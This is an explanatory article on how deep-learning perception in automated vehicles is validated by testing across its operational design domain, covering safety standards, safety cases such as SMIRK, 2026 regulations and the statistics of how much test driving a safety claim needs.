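# Validating deep-learning perception in automated driving by testing across its operational design domain

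## Driving perception, its operating conditions and the question of explanation

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer system does some or all of the driving. Perception is the part of that system that turns sensor data into a description of the road, its users and the free space around the vehicle. Developers build it mostly from deep neural networks (DNNs), functions with millions of parameters or more that engineers fit to data instead of setting by hand. Robotaxis that depend on such networks already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The title of Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the distance its fleet has covered.

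Nobody can fully explain how a network of this size gets from an image to its output. Engineers therefore treat it largely as a black box, judging it by its inputs and outputs. They run it on recorded and simulated scenes and on the road, and count its errors. Developers, researchers and regulators disagree on whether such testing can show that perception is safe in all the conditions a vehicle will meet.

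### From the camera to the brake

A car is approaching a pedestrian crossing at night at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second, when a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) divides the standard modular pipeline into sensing, perception, planning and control. Information about the woman has to pass through all four stages.

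The camera records a grid of pixels, each stored as a few numbers for colour and brightness. In the patch that shows the woman, those numbers differ little from the numbers for the dark road behind her. A detection network processes the whole grid and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" or "car" and a confidence score. Software then discards every box whose score falls below a threshold, which removes the woman from the list if her box scores too low.

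Tracking links an object's boxes across successive images into a history, which yields its speed and direction. Flickering detections make this hard. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network may detect an object only sporadically over a short video in which almost nothing changes, or give it very different confidence from one frame to the next. The tracker then has to bridge the gaps or drop the object.

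Fusion combines camera data with data from other sensors. Lidar measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, so it does not need street lamps. Waymo says lidar captures the exact shape of the scene, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's software matches the lidar measurements to the corresponding camera pixels, which gives each object a position in three dimensions. A woman the camera network misses may still show up in the lidar data as an upright shape at the kerb.

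Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Planning then chooses a path and speed, and control turns these into brake pressure. Each stage relies on the output of the earlier ones. If detection fails and no other sensor makes up for it, there is no track to predict from, the planner's input shows an empty crossing, and the car does not stop even though every part of it is in working order. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, examines this hazard.

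### What a network learns, and why nobody can read it back

Training starts from images on which people have marked the right answers, for instance a box round every pedestrian. Write x_i for an image, y_i for its label and f_θ for the network with parameters θ. Training looks for values of θ that make the average error over N examples small:

(1/N) · Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the label. The training software computes the loss on a batch of images, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes and repeats the process many times.

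This procedure is an awkward fit for safety work. Abrecht and colleagues observe that the average gives every example equal weight, while safety engineers calculate risk as exposure (how often a situation occurs) times severity. The standard loss for classification treats mistaking a person for road as no worse than mistaking a bus for a truck, unless engineers add weights.

The formula also does not specify how the network should distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post. In older systems, engineers designed the visual features and knew what each one responded to. A DNN's features emerge from training, and Abrecht and colleagues describe them as mostly counterintuitive to humans because they operate on raw pixels rather than on anything with a meaning. Large numbers of artificial neurons then combine these features through non-linear functions. When the network misses the woman, an engineer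 can print every parameter and intermediate value but will not find a line for "dark coat" or a rule that misfired, only very many small contributions that added up to a score below the threshold. Evaluation therefore consists of what Abrecht and colleagues call "mostly statistical tests of a black box". They add that two networks can perform equally well by their loss and still have completely different weaknesses, none of them obvious.

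### Where perception ends

In the modular pipeline, perception outputs a list of objects that a tester can compare with the labels. Newer designs separate perception less clearly from the rest of the system. Understanding AI quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company used to prefer an explicit, modular approach because it was much easier to debug, but gave it up because "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla and the British company Wayve now describe systems in which one large network handles the whole task from sensor data to driving.

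Waymo's design is somewhere in between. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a sensor fusion encoder that outputs recognisable objects along with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose format is learned in training. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, adds an interpretation of the whole scene, such as that the vehicle ahead is on fire. A decoder uses both to produce predictions and candidate trajectories. During training, error signals pass backwards from the decoder into the encoder, so the quality of the driving shapes what the encoder passes on. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, again in Understanding AI, points out that "end-to-end" refers to this way of training and not to an architecture, so a system with modules can still be trained end to end.

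This difference affects what a tester can check. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving network that compresses the images from several cameras into a small set of learned tokens and generates trajectories from them. Such a network may not produce a list of detected objects, in which case a tester can't check whether perception missed the woman at the crossing, only whether the planned path would have hit her. With Waymo's hybrid, a tester can check the objects. Understanding AI names validation as one advantage of separate modules, because engineers know what each module is supposed to do and can test it on its own. But the hybrid's embeddings also influence the driving, and testers have no correct answer to compare an embedding with.

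Waymo's other safeguard is a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo presents this layer as its answer to the black-box failures of purely end-to-end networks. The layer can check for a collision with the woman only if it is given her position, so the question about perception still applies.

### Who drives, and under which conditions

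How heavily safety relies on perception depends on whether a human is supervising. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's widely used standard, defines six levels. Level 0 has no driving automation. At Level 1 (driver assistance) the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 (partial automation) it handles both. A human driver supervises throughout at both levels. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the entire dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking and responding to traffic. A Level 3 system (conditional automation) still needs a person ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system (high automation) handles its own failures within set limits, and a Level 5 system (full automation) does so without those limits.

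ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of a Level 3 traffic-jam feature that drives on a congested freeway and needs a human to take over driving when the traffic clears. In another example, a Level 4 ride-hailing vehicle carries customers around a fixed area in driverless operation, meaning that anyone on board is only a passenger.

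The level of automation describes the feature in use, not the car, so one car can run at different levels on a single trip. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scheme because it intervenes only for a moment. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for noticing a pedestrian the system misses, even after they have stopped watching the road, while in a Level 4 taxi nobody has that responsibility.

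The limits of a feature make up its operational design domain (ODD). Abrecht and colleagues quote the J3016 definition: the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". It goes on to name restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), a filing with the California regulator, contains a real one:

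| Condition | Waymo's driverless service in California |
|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain and fog; no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | All hours of day and night |
| Area | Mapped parts of the state, which since an approval in November 2025 take in San Diego and Sacramento |
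| On leaving these conditions | The vehicle should bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", typically a safe stop |

Waymo reserves the right to narrow these conditions for some or all of its cars at any time. The domain is still very wide, and the dark crossing falls well within it, with or without thick fog.

An ODD describes conditions in words such as "fog" and "night", while the network receives pixels. This gap allows distribution shift, a difference between the data on which engineers trained or tested a network and the data it receives in use. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish two sources. The first is change over time, as seasons and fashions change, sensors age, and new objects appear, such as electric scooters, whose riders an older detector would generally label as pedestrians. The second, which they call domain mismatch, is data that were unsuitable from the start because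 they came from another camera, another region or a simulator. A new camera model can alter every pixel while the ODD stays the same. If the test images differ from those on the road, the test score misstates performance on the road, and engineers will not notice the error unless they check for it.

### How a weakness becomes a hazard

The car at the crossing had no broken part. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers this kind of danger under the term safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). According to *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021), the danger typically comes from perception, because sensors have inherent limitations even when they work as built. The standard's model of cause and effect has four links, and all of them appear in the crossing example.

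A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a component that works as built, and it is present before the car sets out. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements, such as a failure to require that the detector work at unlit crossings. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of an object detector whose detection rate is too low. Suppose the network at the crossing has a low detection rate for people in dark clothes at night, which does no harm on most trips.

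A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns a latent weakness into a wrong output. It is often a combination, such as a dark coat, a missing street lamp and a wet road that reflects the headlights. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) lists bad weather and poor reflections among the usual triggers for sensors.

An output insufficiency is a wrong output. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives missed objects, ghost objects and wrongly predicted trajectories as examples. Here, the woman is missing from the list of objects. Hazardous behaviour follows if the error affects the vehicle's motion and the car holds its speed. Whether anyone is harmed then depends on where she is and whether she jumps back.

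The causal chain can be interrupted at any step. Abrecht and colleagues imagine a road sign that requires drivers to stop but is new to the network. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires a stop, the output is wrong but the car behaves correctly. Hazardous behaviour can also be a failure to act. In the worked example in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), plates of ice lie on a truck ahead, the vehicle's sensing is insufficient, and the hazardous behaviour is that the vehicle does not adjust its distance.

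Triggering conditions are the hard part of this chain for testers, because a test reveals an insufficiency only if it contains a condition that triggers it, and nobody has a full list of such conditions for a DNN. The SOTIF method divides scenarios into known and unknown, hazardous and harmless, and developers work to shrink the hazardous groups, including the undiscovered one. Abrecht and colleagues start the chain one step earlier, with the source of the insufficiency, such as a training set with no similar signs in it. They argue that very different causes can produce the same missed object and that each may need its own remedy, so knowing that the network missed the woman does not tell an engineer what to fix.

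### Three things called explanation

Engineers who say that a network's failure is "unexplained" may mean any of three things.

People may want the reason for a single output, such as a network's failure to detect a woman. The explanation could be a heat map of the pixels that raised or lowered the score of her bounding box. Researchers call this a local explanation, and the University of York's *Interpretability techniques* recommends asking whether such an explanation is faithful to the system's internal process. A map can look sensible and still misdescribe what the network computed.

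Someone asking for an explanation may instead want an account of the whole mechanism that covers which features the network has learned, how it combines them, and therefore how it would respond to untested images. Nobody has such an account for a perception network of realistic size. The terms for these kinds of explanation are used loosely. Pavlitska and colleagues note that much of the literature reserves "explainability" for explanations after the fact and "interpretability" for models that are transparent by design, but they follow the automotive standards and use "explainability" more broadly.

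An accident investigator wants an engineering account of why the failure happened and what would have prevented it. For example, the training images might have contained few people in dark clothes at unlit crossings, glare from the wet road might have reduced the contrast, and the threshold might have removed a weak detection that a later stage could have used. Engineers can test this account without understanding individual neurons. They add the missing images, retrain the network, rerun the scene with and without the glare, and check whether the misses stop. Researchers at the University of York refer to this need when they write that users, developers and regulators must understand what a car has seen and done, and why. Their example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car failed to recognise as a pedestrian.

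Having one of these does not provide the others. A heat map of one image gives little information about the next, and even a complete account of the mechanism would not explain why the training set had so few dark coats.

### The question and three answers

The dispute is over whether testing a perception system's behaviour across its operational design domain (ODD) can show that it is safe when nobody can explain how it works. Everyone involved wants testing, but they disagree about what they can conclude from it about conditions that no test covered.

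Some hold that behavioural evidence is enough. Licensing authorities pass human drivers on an examination and a record, without any theory of how the visual cortex picks out a pedestrian, and on this view machines should be treated the same way. People who hold this view take safety to mean a low enough rate of harm over a wide enough range of conditions, which can be measured directly. They can also support continued testing after launch. Simon Burton, writing as a safety expert at the car supplier Bosch, holds that a perfect assurance argument is never possible at the design stage, and wants continuous monitoring in the field to catch weaknesses that the tests missed.

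Others answer that behavioural evidence cannot support the claim alone. Tests sample a practically endless variety of scenes, and good behaviour on that sample supports a prediction about the rest only if the network responds to the rest in a similar way. They say there is little reason to assume this of an opaque network. Abrecht and colleagues count incomprehensibility as a safety concern in its own right because it limits the argument a developer can make. Pavlitska and colleagues list the hazard that people who cannot debug a model may not find its failure modes until it is in operation.

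A middle position is that partial explanation can fill the gap. Its supporters expect that even a partial account of how a network works would show testers where to look next and give them better grounds for trusting results they already have. For example, testers might learn that a pedestrian detector relies heavily on the stripes of the crossing. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) sorts explanation methods by the purposes for which people want an explanation. On that approach, a method should be judged by whether it serves the purpose at hand, which here is to support a safety claim.

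## The safety argument and what standards require

A developer who wants to call perception safe has to get from test results to a claim about scenes that no test contained. The usual form for this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the evidence is testing across the ODD, the argument needs five premises:

1. The written description of the ODD covers the conditions that matter to perception.
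2. The tests represent that ODD, both in the situations they contain and in how often each one occurs on the road.
3. The error rate in the tests is low enough, given what the rest of the vehicle does with an error.
4. The system and the world stay as they were during the tests.
5. When the system or the world changes, or the vehicle leaves its ODD, something catches the departure in time.

If all five hold, the risk on the road is close to the risk in the tests. That risk can be written as a sum over the situations s in the ODD:

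R = Σ p(s) · e(s) · h(s)

Here p(s) is the probability that situation s occurs in service, and the set of these probabilities is the operational profile. e(s) is the probability that perception gets the situation wrong, and h(s) is the average harm when it does. Tests estimate e(s). The ODD description lists the situations, and any situation missing from the list is left out of the sum, with nothing in the total to show the omission. The harm depends on the rest of the car, including its other sensors.

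### Behaviour or mechanism

Testers measure the error rate by comparing the network's outputs with labels and counting the errors, which requires no theory of how the network works.

The claim that the tests represent the ODD can also rest on statistics alone, provided that testers draw their scenes at random from the driving the vehicles will actually do. Random sampling works however complex the network is, because it requires no knowledge of how the network produces its outputs. But developers seldom rely on such a sample, because it would contain very few of the rare events they worry about. Instead, they stage those events on a track, simulate them, or search recordings for them. They then have to argue that the events they tested, such as crossings in the dark, resemble the untested ones in the respects to which the network responds, which is a claim about the network's mechanism.

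The same difficulty arises earlier, when the ODD is described. Everyone lists "night" and "rain" because engineers know how darkness and water affect a camera. The other properties that belong in the description depend on what the network has learned to use, and Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine all the relevant ones.

Stability after a change is easier to defend for conventional software, because an engineer can often show that changing one module doesn't affect another. Retraining a network can change every parameter, and an unchanged test score afterwards is weak evidence of stability because two networks with the same score can have different weaknesses. Developers can again rely on evidence from behaviour, by repeating the tests after each change and monitoring the fleet. Runtime monitors have to detect departures from the operational design domain.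 Developers can test these monitors like any other component, though many are themselves networks.

Only some of the premises require an appeal to mechanism, mostly when the developer can't sample real-world operation at random or keep the system unchanged.

### The Bosch list of concerns

Abrecht and colleagues, all at Bosch, have compiled fourteen "safety concerns", meaning sources of functional insufficiency in a perception network. They sort these into four groups by origin. The last column of the table below lists the premises each group threatens.

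| Origin | Concerns | Premises under threat |
|---|---|---|
| The open world | Limits on how far anyone can specify the ODD; gaps in coverage; change over time | ODD description, representative tests, stability |
| Data | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; bias; domain mismatch | Representative tests, measured error rate |
| The network | Side effects of choices in training; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility | Representative tests, catching departures |
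| Evaluation | Gaps between what developers intend, specify and get; metrics that ignore safety; unknown outputs in rare cases | ODD description, measured error rate |

A camera records many nearly identical images in a few seconds. If neighbouring frames land in both the training set and the test set, the network is tested on images much like those it was trained on, and its score comes out too high. Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, guards against this by assigning each city to only one of the sets. Even without copying images between sets, developers can leak information by repeatedly testing models on the same withheld test set and keeping whichever does best.

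Metrics can also make a detector look worse for driving than it is. A standard average counts a distant pedestrian as heavily as one directly ahead, which can lower the score of a detector that is excellent at close range. Accuracy scores also do not measure delay, even though a correct answer that arrives too late is as bad as a wrong one.

Only the concerns about the network itself are specific to deep learning. Brittleness means that a change can drastically alter the output without altering the meaning of the scene. In one experiment cited in the Bosch paper, researchers pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey, and the network detected a person. Confidence scores offer limited protection because the usual score assumes that every object belongs to one of a fixed list of classes. When an object belongs to none of them, the score cannot serve as the probability that the output is right.

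Incomprehensibility is the most far-reaching concern because it leaves developers with little beyond the black-box statistical tests described earlier. They can show that errors were rare in the sample, but can say much less about why errors should be rare elsewhere.

Statistical tests can provide useful evidence about a black box. Regulators approve many drugs this way, sometimes with only a hazy idea of how the drug works. Much of the list also has behavioural remedies, such as cleaner data splits, better labels, metrics weighted by danger, and separate scores for rare conditions. The Bosch paper recommends several of these, and it concedes that residual risk from unknown influences affects any automated driving system, with or without neural networks. A hand-written detector would also meet objects its programmers had never imagined. The safety claim that matters is about the whole vehicle,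 which can tolerate many errors in one network if the other sensors make up for them.

The analogy is weakest on sampling and stability. A drug stays the same molecule after approval, while developers retrain networks and streets change. Abrecht and colleagues point out that drawing an independent sample of all driving scenes is very difficult, especially when rare events carry a large part of the risk. The reply therefore succeeds to the extent that a developer can sample from real service and keep the system unchanged. The required sample size is a separate and severe problem.

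### What the engineering standards ask for

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3), with higher numbers being worse. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's table, which is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is "QM", for which ordinary quality management is enough. If a hardware fault blanks a driverless taxi's detector near a busy crossing, the injury may be fatal (S3),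 the situation is common (E4) and nobody is at the wheel to correct it (C3). The total is 10, so the hazard is rated ASIL D.

For software, a higher level means more rigorous development methods, which assume that a person can read the program. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, describe where this assumption fails, and their points also apply to road vehicles. Engineers normally trace each piece of source code to the requirement it implements, which is impossible for a learned parameter. They also check that the tests have exercised all the code. A network's code is a short, repetitive calculation, so a single random image can run nearly all of it, which makes a high coverage score meaningless. People can hardly review the network's logic either. ISO 26262 does not require a neural network to be explained, but its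 established methods depend on logic that people can read, which an unexplained network lacks.

ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, suits perception better. It requires developers to validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in operation for new risks. Developers may use one of several principles to justify calling the risk acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues include the principles that the new system is at least as good overall as the one it replaces, that its benefits outweigh any new risks, and that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

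According to Abrecht and colleagues, safety standards require developers to understand a function's insufficiencies. Developers must therefore know its weaknesses, but not necessarily the mechanism behind them. Understanding the mechanism is one way to find weaknesses, but a developer can also learn that a detector performs badly in fog by testing it in fog.

Three other standards address parts of the safety argument. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case for a whole autonomous product and lets the developer choose the evidence. ISO 34502 provides a framework for evaluating safety through scenarios. ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy for describing an ODD, with categories for scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects. Both ISO standards are relevant to the ODD description and the choice of tests because they cover the conditions around the vehicle,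 but they do not address the inner workings of a network. All three standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, was written specifically for AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and lays out a life cycle that runs from a safety argument through requirements, data, training and testing to monitoring after launch. Developers must link each safety requirement to requirements on the dataset. They must also approve a modified AI system again before releasing it, which directly addresses the problem of stability.

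### From a hazard to a number

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm show how a developer applies these documents together, using the example of a Level 2 feature that lets the driver take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Suppose the car is on a similar road beside the motorway, and perception wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

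Under ISO 26262, the engineers rate unintended activation S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These add up to 6, so the component is rated QM and needs no special safety treatment. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability are enough to require an assessment of the residual risk. The paper's main point is that a component can look harmless in the fault analysis and still be dangerous when nothing is broken.

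They then derive requirements for the component that decides whether the car is inside its ODD:

- Accuracy may fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by 5 metres, the camera image is noisy or the weather is moderately bad.
- The component must classify at least 99% of cases correctly by day and night, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.
- Accuracy may differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads.
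- It must compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score drops below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds.

All of these concern behaviour. A tester could check every one without examining the network's internals, and none requires an explanation of why the network classified a road as it did.

The numbers also show how heavily the argument depends on its third premise. Five scores a second comes to 180,000 in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors in that time, while the other half of the requirement permits one. The two limits can only be similarly strict if "classification" means something longer than a single score, such as a whole stretch of road. A tester would need to know which meaning applies.

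Abbaspour and colleagues suggest a target for the vehicle of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 1,000 kilometres in ten hours, and one false classification in that distance is a thousand times the target rate. The component could therefore meet its requirement while the car missed its target, unless at least 999 out of 1,000 false classifications led to no undesired event. That may be the case, since most would not coincide with a difficult bend or an inattentive driver, but showing it requires evidence from the vehicle and its drivers as well as the network. Abbaspour and colleagues propose to measure the resulting risk and tighten the requirements if it is too high, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. They offer the example as a proof of concept, not a finished safety case.

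### A complete case: SMIRK

Published safety cases for perception are scarce, and the best-known open one is for a research system. It follows AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York and presented in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* describes AMLAS as six stages that combine a development process with reusable patterns for the safety argument. The stages cover the scope of the safety case, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the trained model and its deployment in the larger system. Engineers produce evidence at each stage and attach it to the matching claim in the argument.

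*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the whole method to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that responds to pedestrians. The team came from the research institute RISE and several Swedish engineering firms, and released both the system and its safety case for reuse.

The top-level claim of the safety argument is that, within a defined ODD, the learned component meets the safety requirements that the system places on it. The system as a whole must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "only if" matters because a car that brakes hard unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

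One level down, the engineers turn this into requirements for the pedestrian detector. Some specify its performance, such as how many pedestrians it must find and how accurately it must locate them. Others cover its robustness to differences in people's pose, size and appearance. The engineers then require the image data to be relevant to the ODD, complete, accurate and balanced. SMIRK's images came from a driving simulator, which labels them automatically.

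The training stage covers a second network that flags inputs unlike the training data, so that the brake does not respond to them, as well as the choice of a standard detection network. The lowest level of the argument consists of test results for the detector on images withheld from training and for the whole system in simulated encounters. The evidence about the network therefore comes from testing its behaviour, supported by arguments about the data and the process.

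SMIRK showed that engineers can write out the whole chain and that outsiders can inspect it, but only for a deliberately minimal ODD in a simulator. Its value as a precedent is limited because whoever builds a simulated world decides what is in it, so the list of conditions can be complete and the tests can match the ODD almost by construction. Those two premises are the hardest to defend on a real street. SMIRK remained a demonstrator, but engineers have since applied AMLAS in healthcare, aerospace and the car industry.

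Explanation can have a more explicit place in a safety case. Thomas and Conrad describe the German rail project safe.trAIn, whose argument for driverless trains has five pillars: adapted processes, redundancy, testing, monitoring, and a "sufficient understanding of the causalities of functional behavior". They also discuss dividing an ODD into very small pieces, each with its own requirements and tests. Explanation methods could then identify which parts of the network help meet each requirement, restoring some of the traceability that older standards call for.

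This is a form of the middle position on explanation that engineers could use. Thomas and Conrad say it would at least partially solve the traceability problem, but that there is still no accepted way to measure whether tests have covered a network's structure. For most safety-critical uses, they expect the network alone to be insufficient, however it is analyzed, and rely on other components to compensate for its errors.

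### What the law requires

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for systems that do all the driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. It approved two texts with a shared technical basis, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation (GTR), because its members belong to two different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how the two texts differ. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and these countries recognise each other's approvals. A GTR is a template that countries such as the United States and China may write into their own law.

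| Where | Instrument | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries under the 1958 treaty | UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force; countries can object until the end of January 2027 |
| Countries under the 1998 treaty | GTR No. 26 | Established on 24 June 2026; no effect until a country adopts it |
| European Union | Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with a consolidated text of March 2026 |
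| China | GB 44721-2026 | Mandatory for new vehicle types from July 2027 and for all types from July 2028 |
| United States | Voluntary federal guidance | Under revision, with comments open until July 2027 |

The UN Regulation is still going through the legal process, although news reports describe it as adopted. A notice from the United Nations (2026) started a six-month period on 30 July, after which the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. That many objections seems unlikely. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the forum's sessions, lists the United States, China, the EU, the UK and Japan among those that voted for the sister text, and shows three abstentions and no votes against.

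Both UN texts cover Level 3 and above. The manufacturer must show, through a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or assessor then reviews the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

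Most of the five premises have a counterpart in these rules. Regulators audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, which concerns the ODD description and the choice of tests. Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and after launch they must monitor performance and report significant safety events. The rules don't set a numerical error rate. They use human performance as the benchmark instead, which is hard to pin down. Thomas and Conrad found the same problem on the railways. A simple assumption of one human error per thousand hours would set a demanding standard for the machine, but studies of actual train drivers suggest that even in good visibility they can avoid only about 30% of collisions with obstacles.

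Much will therefore depend on the people who review the safety cases. Documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs show that the review process is unsettled. In September 2026, the UK pointed out that some requirements in the UN Regulation have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. In October, officials and industry held their first workshop on putting the rules into practice.

China has gone further towards independent testing. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) describes a regime in which reviewers examine the company's safety capability and audit its safety dossier, and a third party then runs confirmatory tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. The benchmark is again a competent, attentive driver. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports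 that a separate mandatory standard for driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN Regulation to its approval system soon after adoption. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a human standard, the careful and competent driver.

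As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, requires companies to report incidents, and its planned voluntary guidance may include chapters on safety cases and verification. Its notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that members of the 1998 treaty are expected to start incorporating a global technical regulation, in whole or in part, or to explain in writing why they cannot.

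The main provisions of the UN and Chinese rules, as set out by Inside Global Tech and SESEC, do not require a manufacturer to explain how a network reaches its outputs. This fits the approach that *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes as technology-neutral and performance-based. The rules expressly call for behavioural evidence, though a manufacturer could also offer an explanation as evidence in a safety case, and a reviewer could presumably ask for one.

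Regulators are now discussing whether that is enough for newer designs. The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system, which would regulate how a company handles data, training, testing and changes. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to renew approval for each model update. This would place a lot of trust in the company's process, because the updated network drives the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for renewed approval of any modified system before release.

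In an October 2026 paper, Japan raised the question of how to explain the decisions of end-to-end systems that use a single AI model. Japan writes that these systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, but that they offer limited visibility into their decisions, their behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and the root causes of an accident are hard to find. It proposes that the UN working group first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amending the rules.

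## How much testing a safety claim needs

Testers who judge a perception system by its behaviour have to decide how much testing is enough. They can calculate the amount exactly in the simplest case, where every trial is drawn at random from real driving, the system stays the same throughout, and no failures occur.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Let p be the highest acceptable failure rate per trial, where a trial might be a mile, an hour or one encounter with a pedestrian. If the true rate were exactly p and the trials were independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure would be (1 − p)^n. The tester chooses n large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

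(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p trials.

The resulting "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would fail at least once in 95% or more of such test programmes. It is easily misread as a 95% probability that the system is good enough. A system that meets the claim can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is half of p, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure, and if its rate is a tenth of p, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants reasonable odds of passing therefore needs a system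 with a failure rate far below p.

The amount of testing needed depends only on p, not on how complex the network is. In Qualcomm's motorway example, the component was allowed one false classification in ten hours, and testers could support that claim with about 30 hours of faultless driving. The suggested target for the vehicle was one undesired event per million kilometres, which would take 3 million faultless kilometres to support, or 30,000 hours at motorway speed.

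### Deaths, injuries and crashes

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to American roads, where human driving led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

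Commoner harms need far less driving:

| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event, to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

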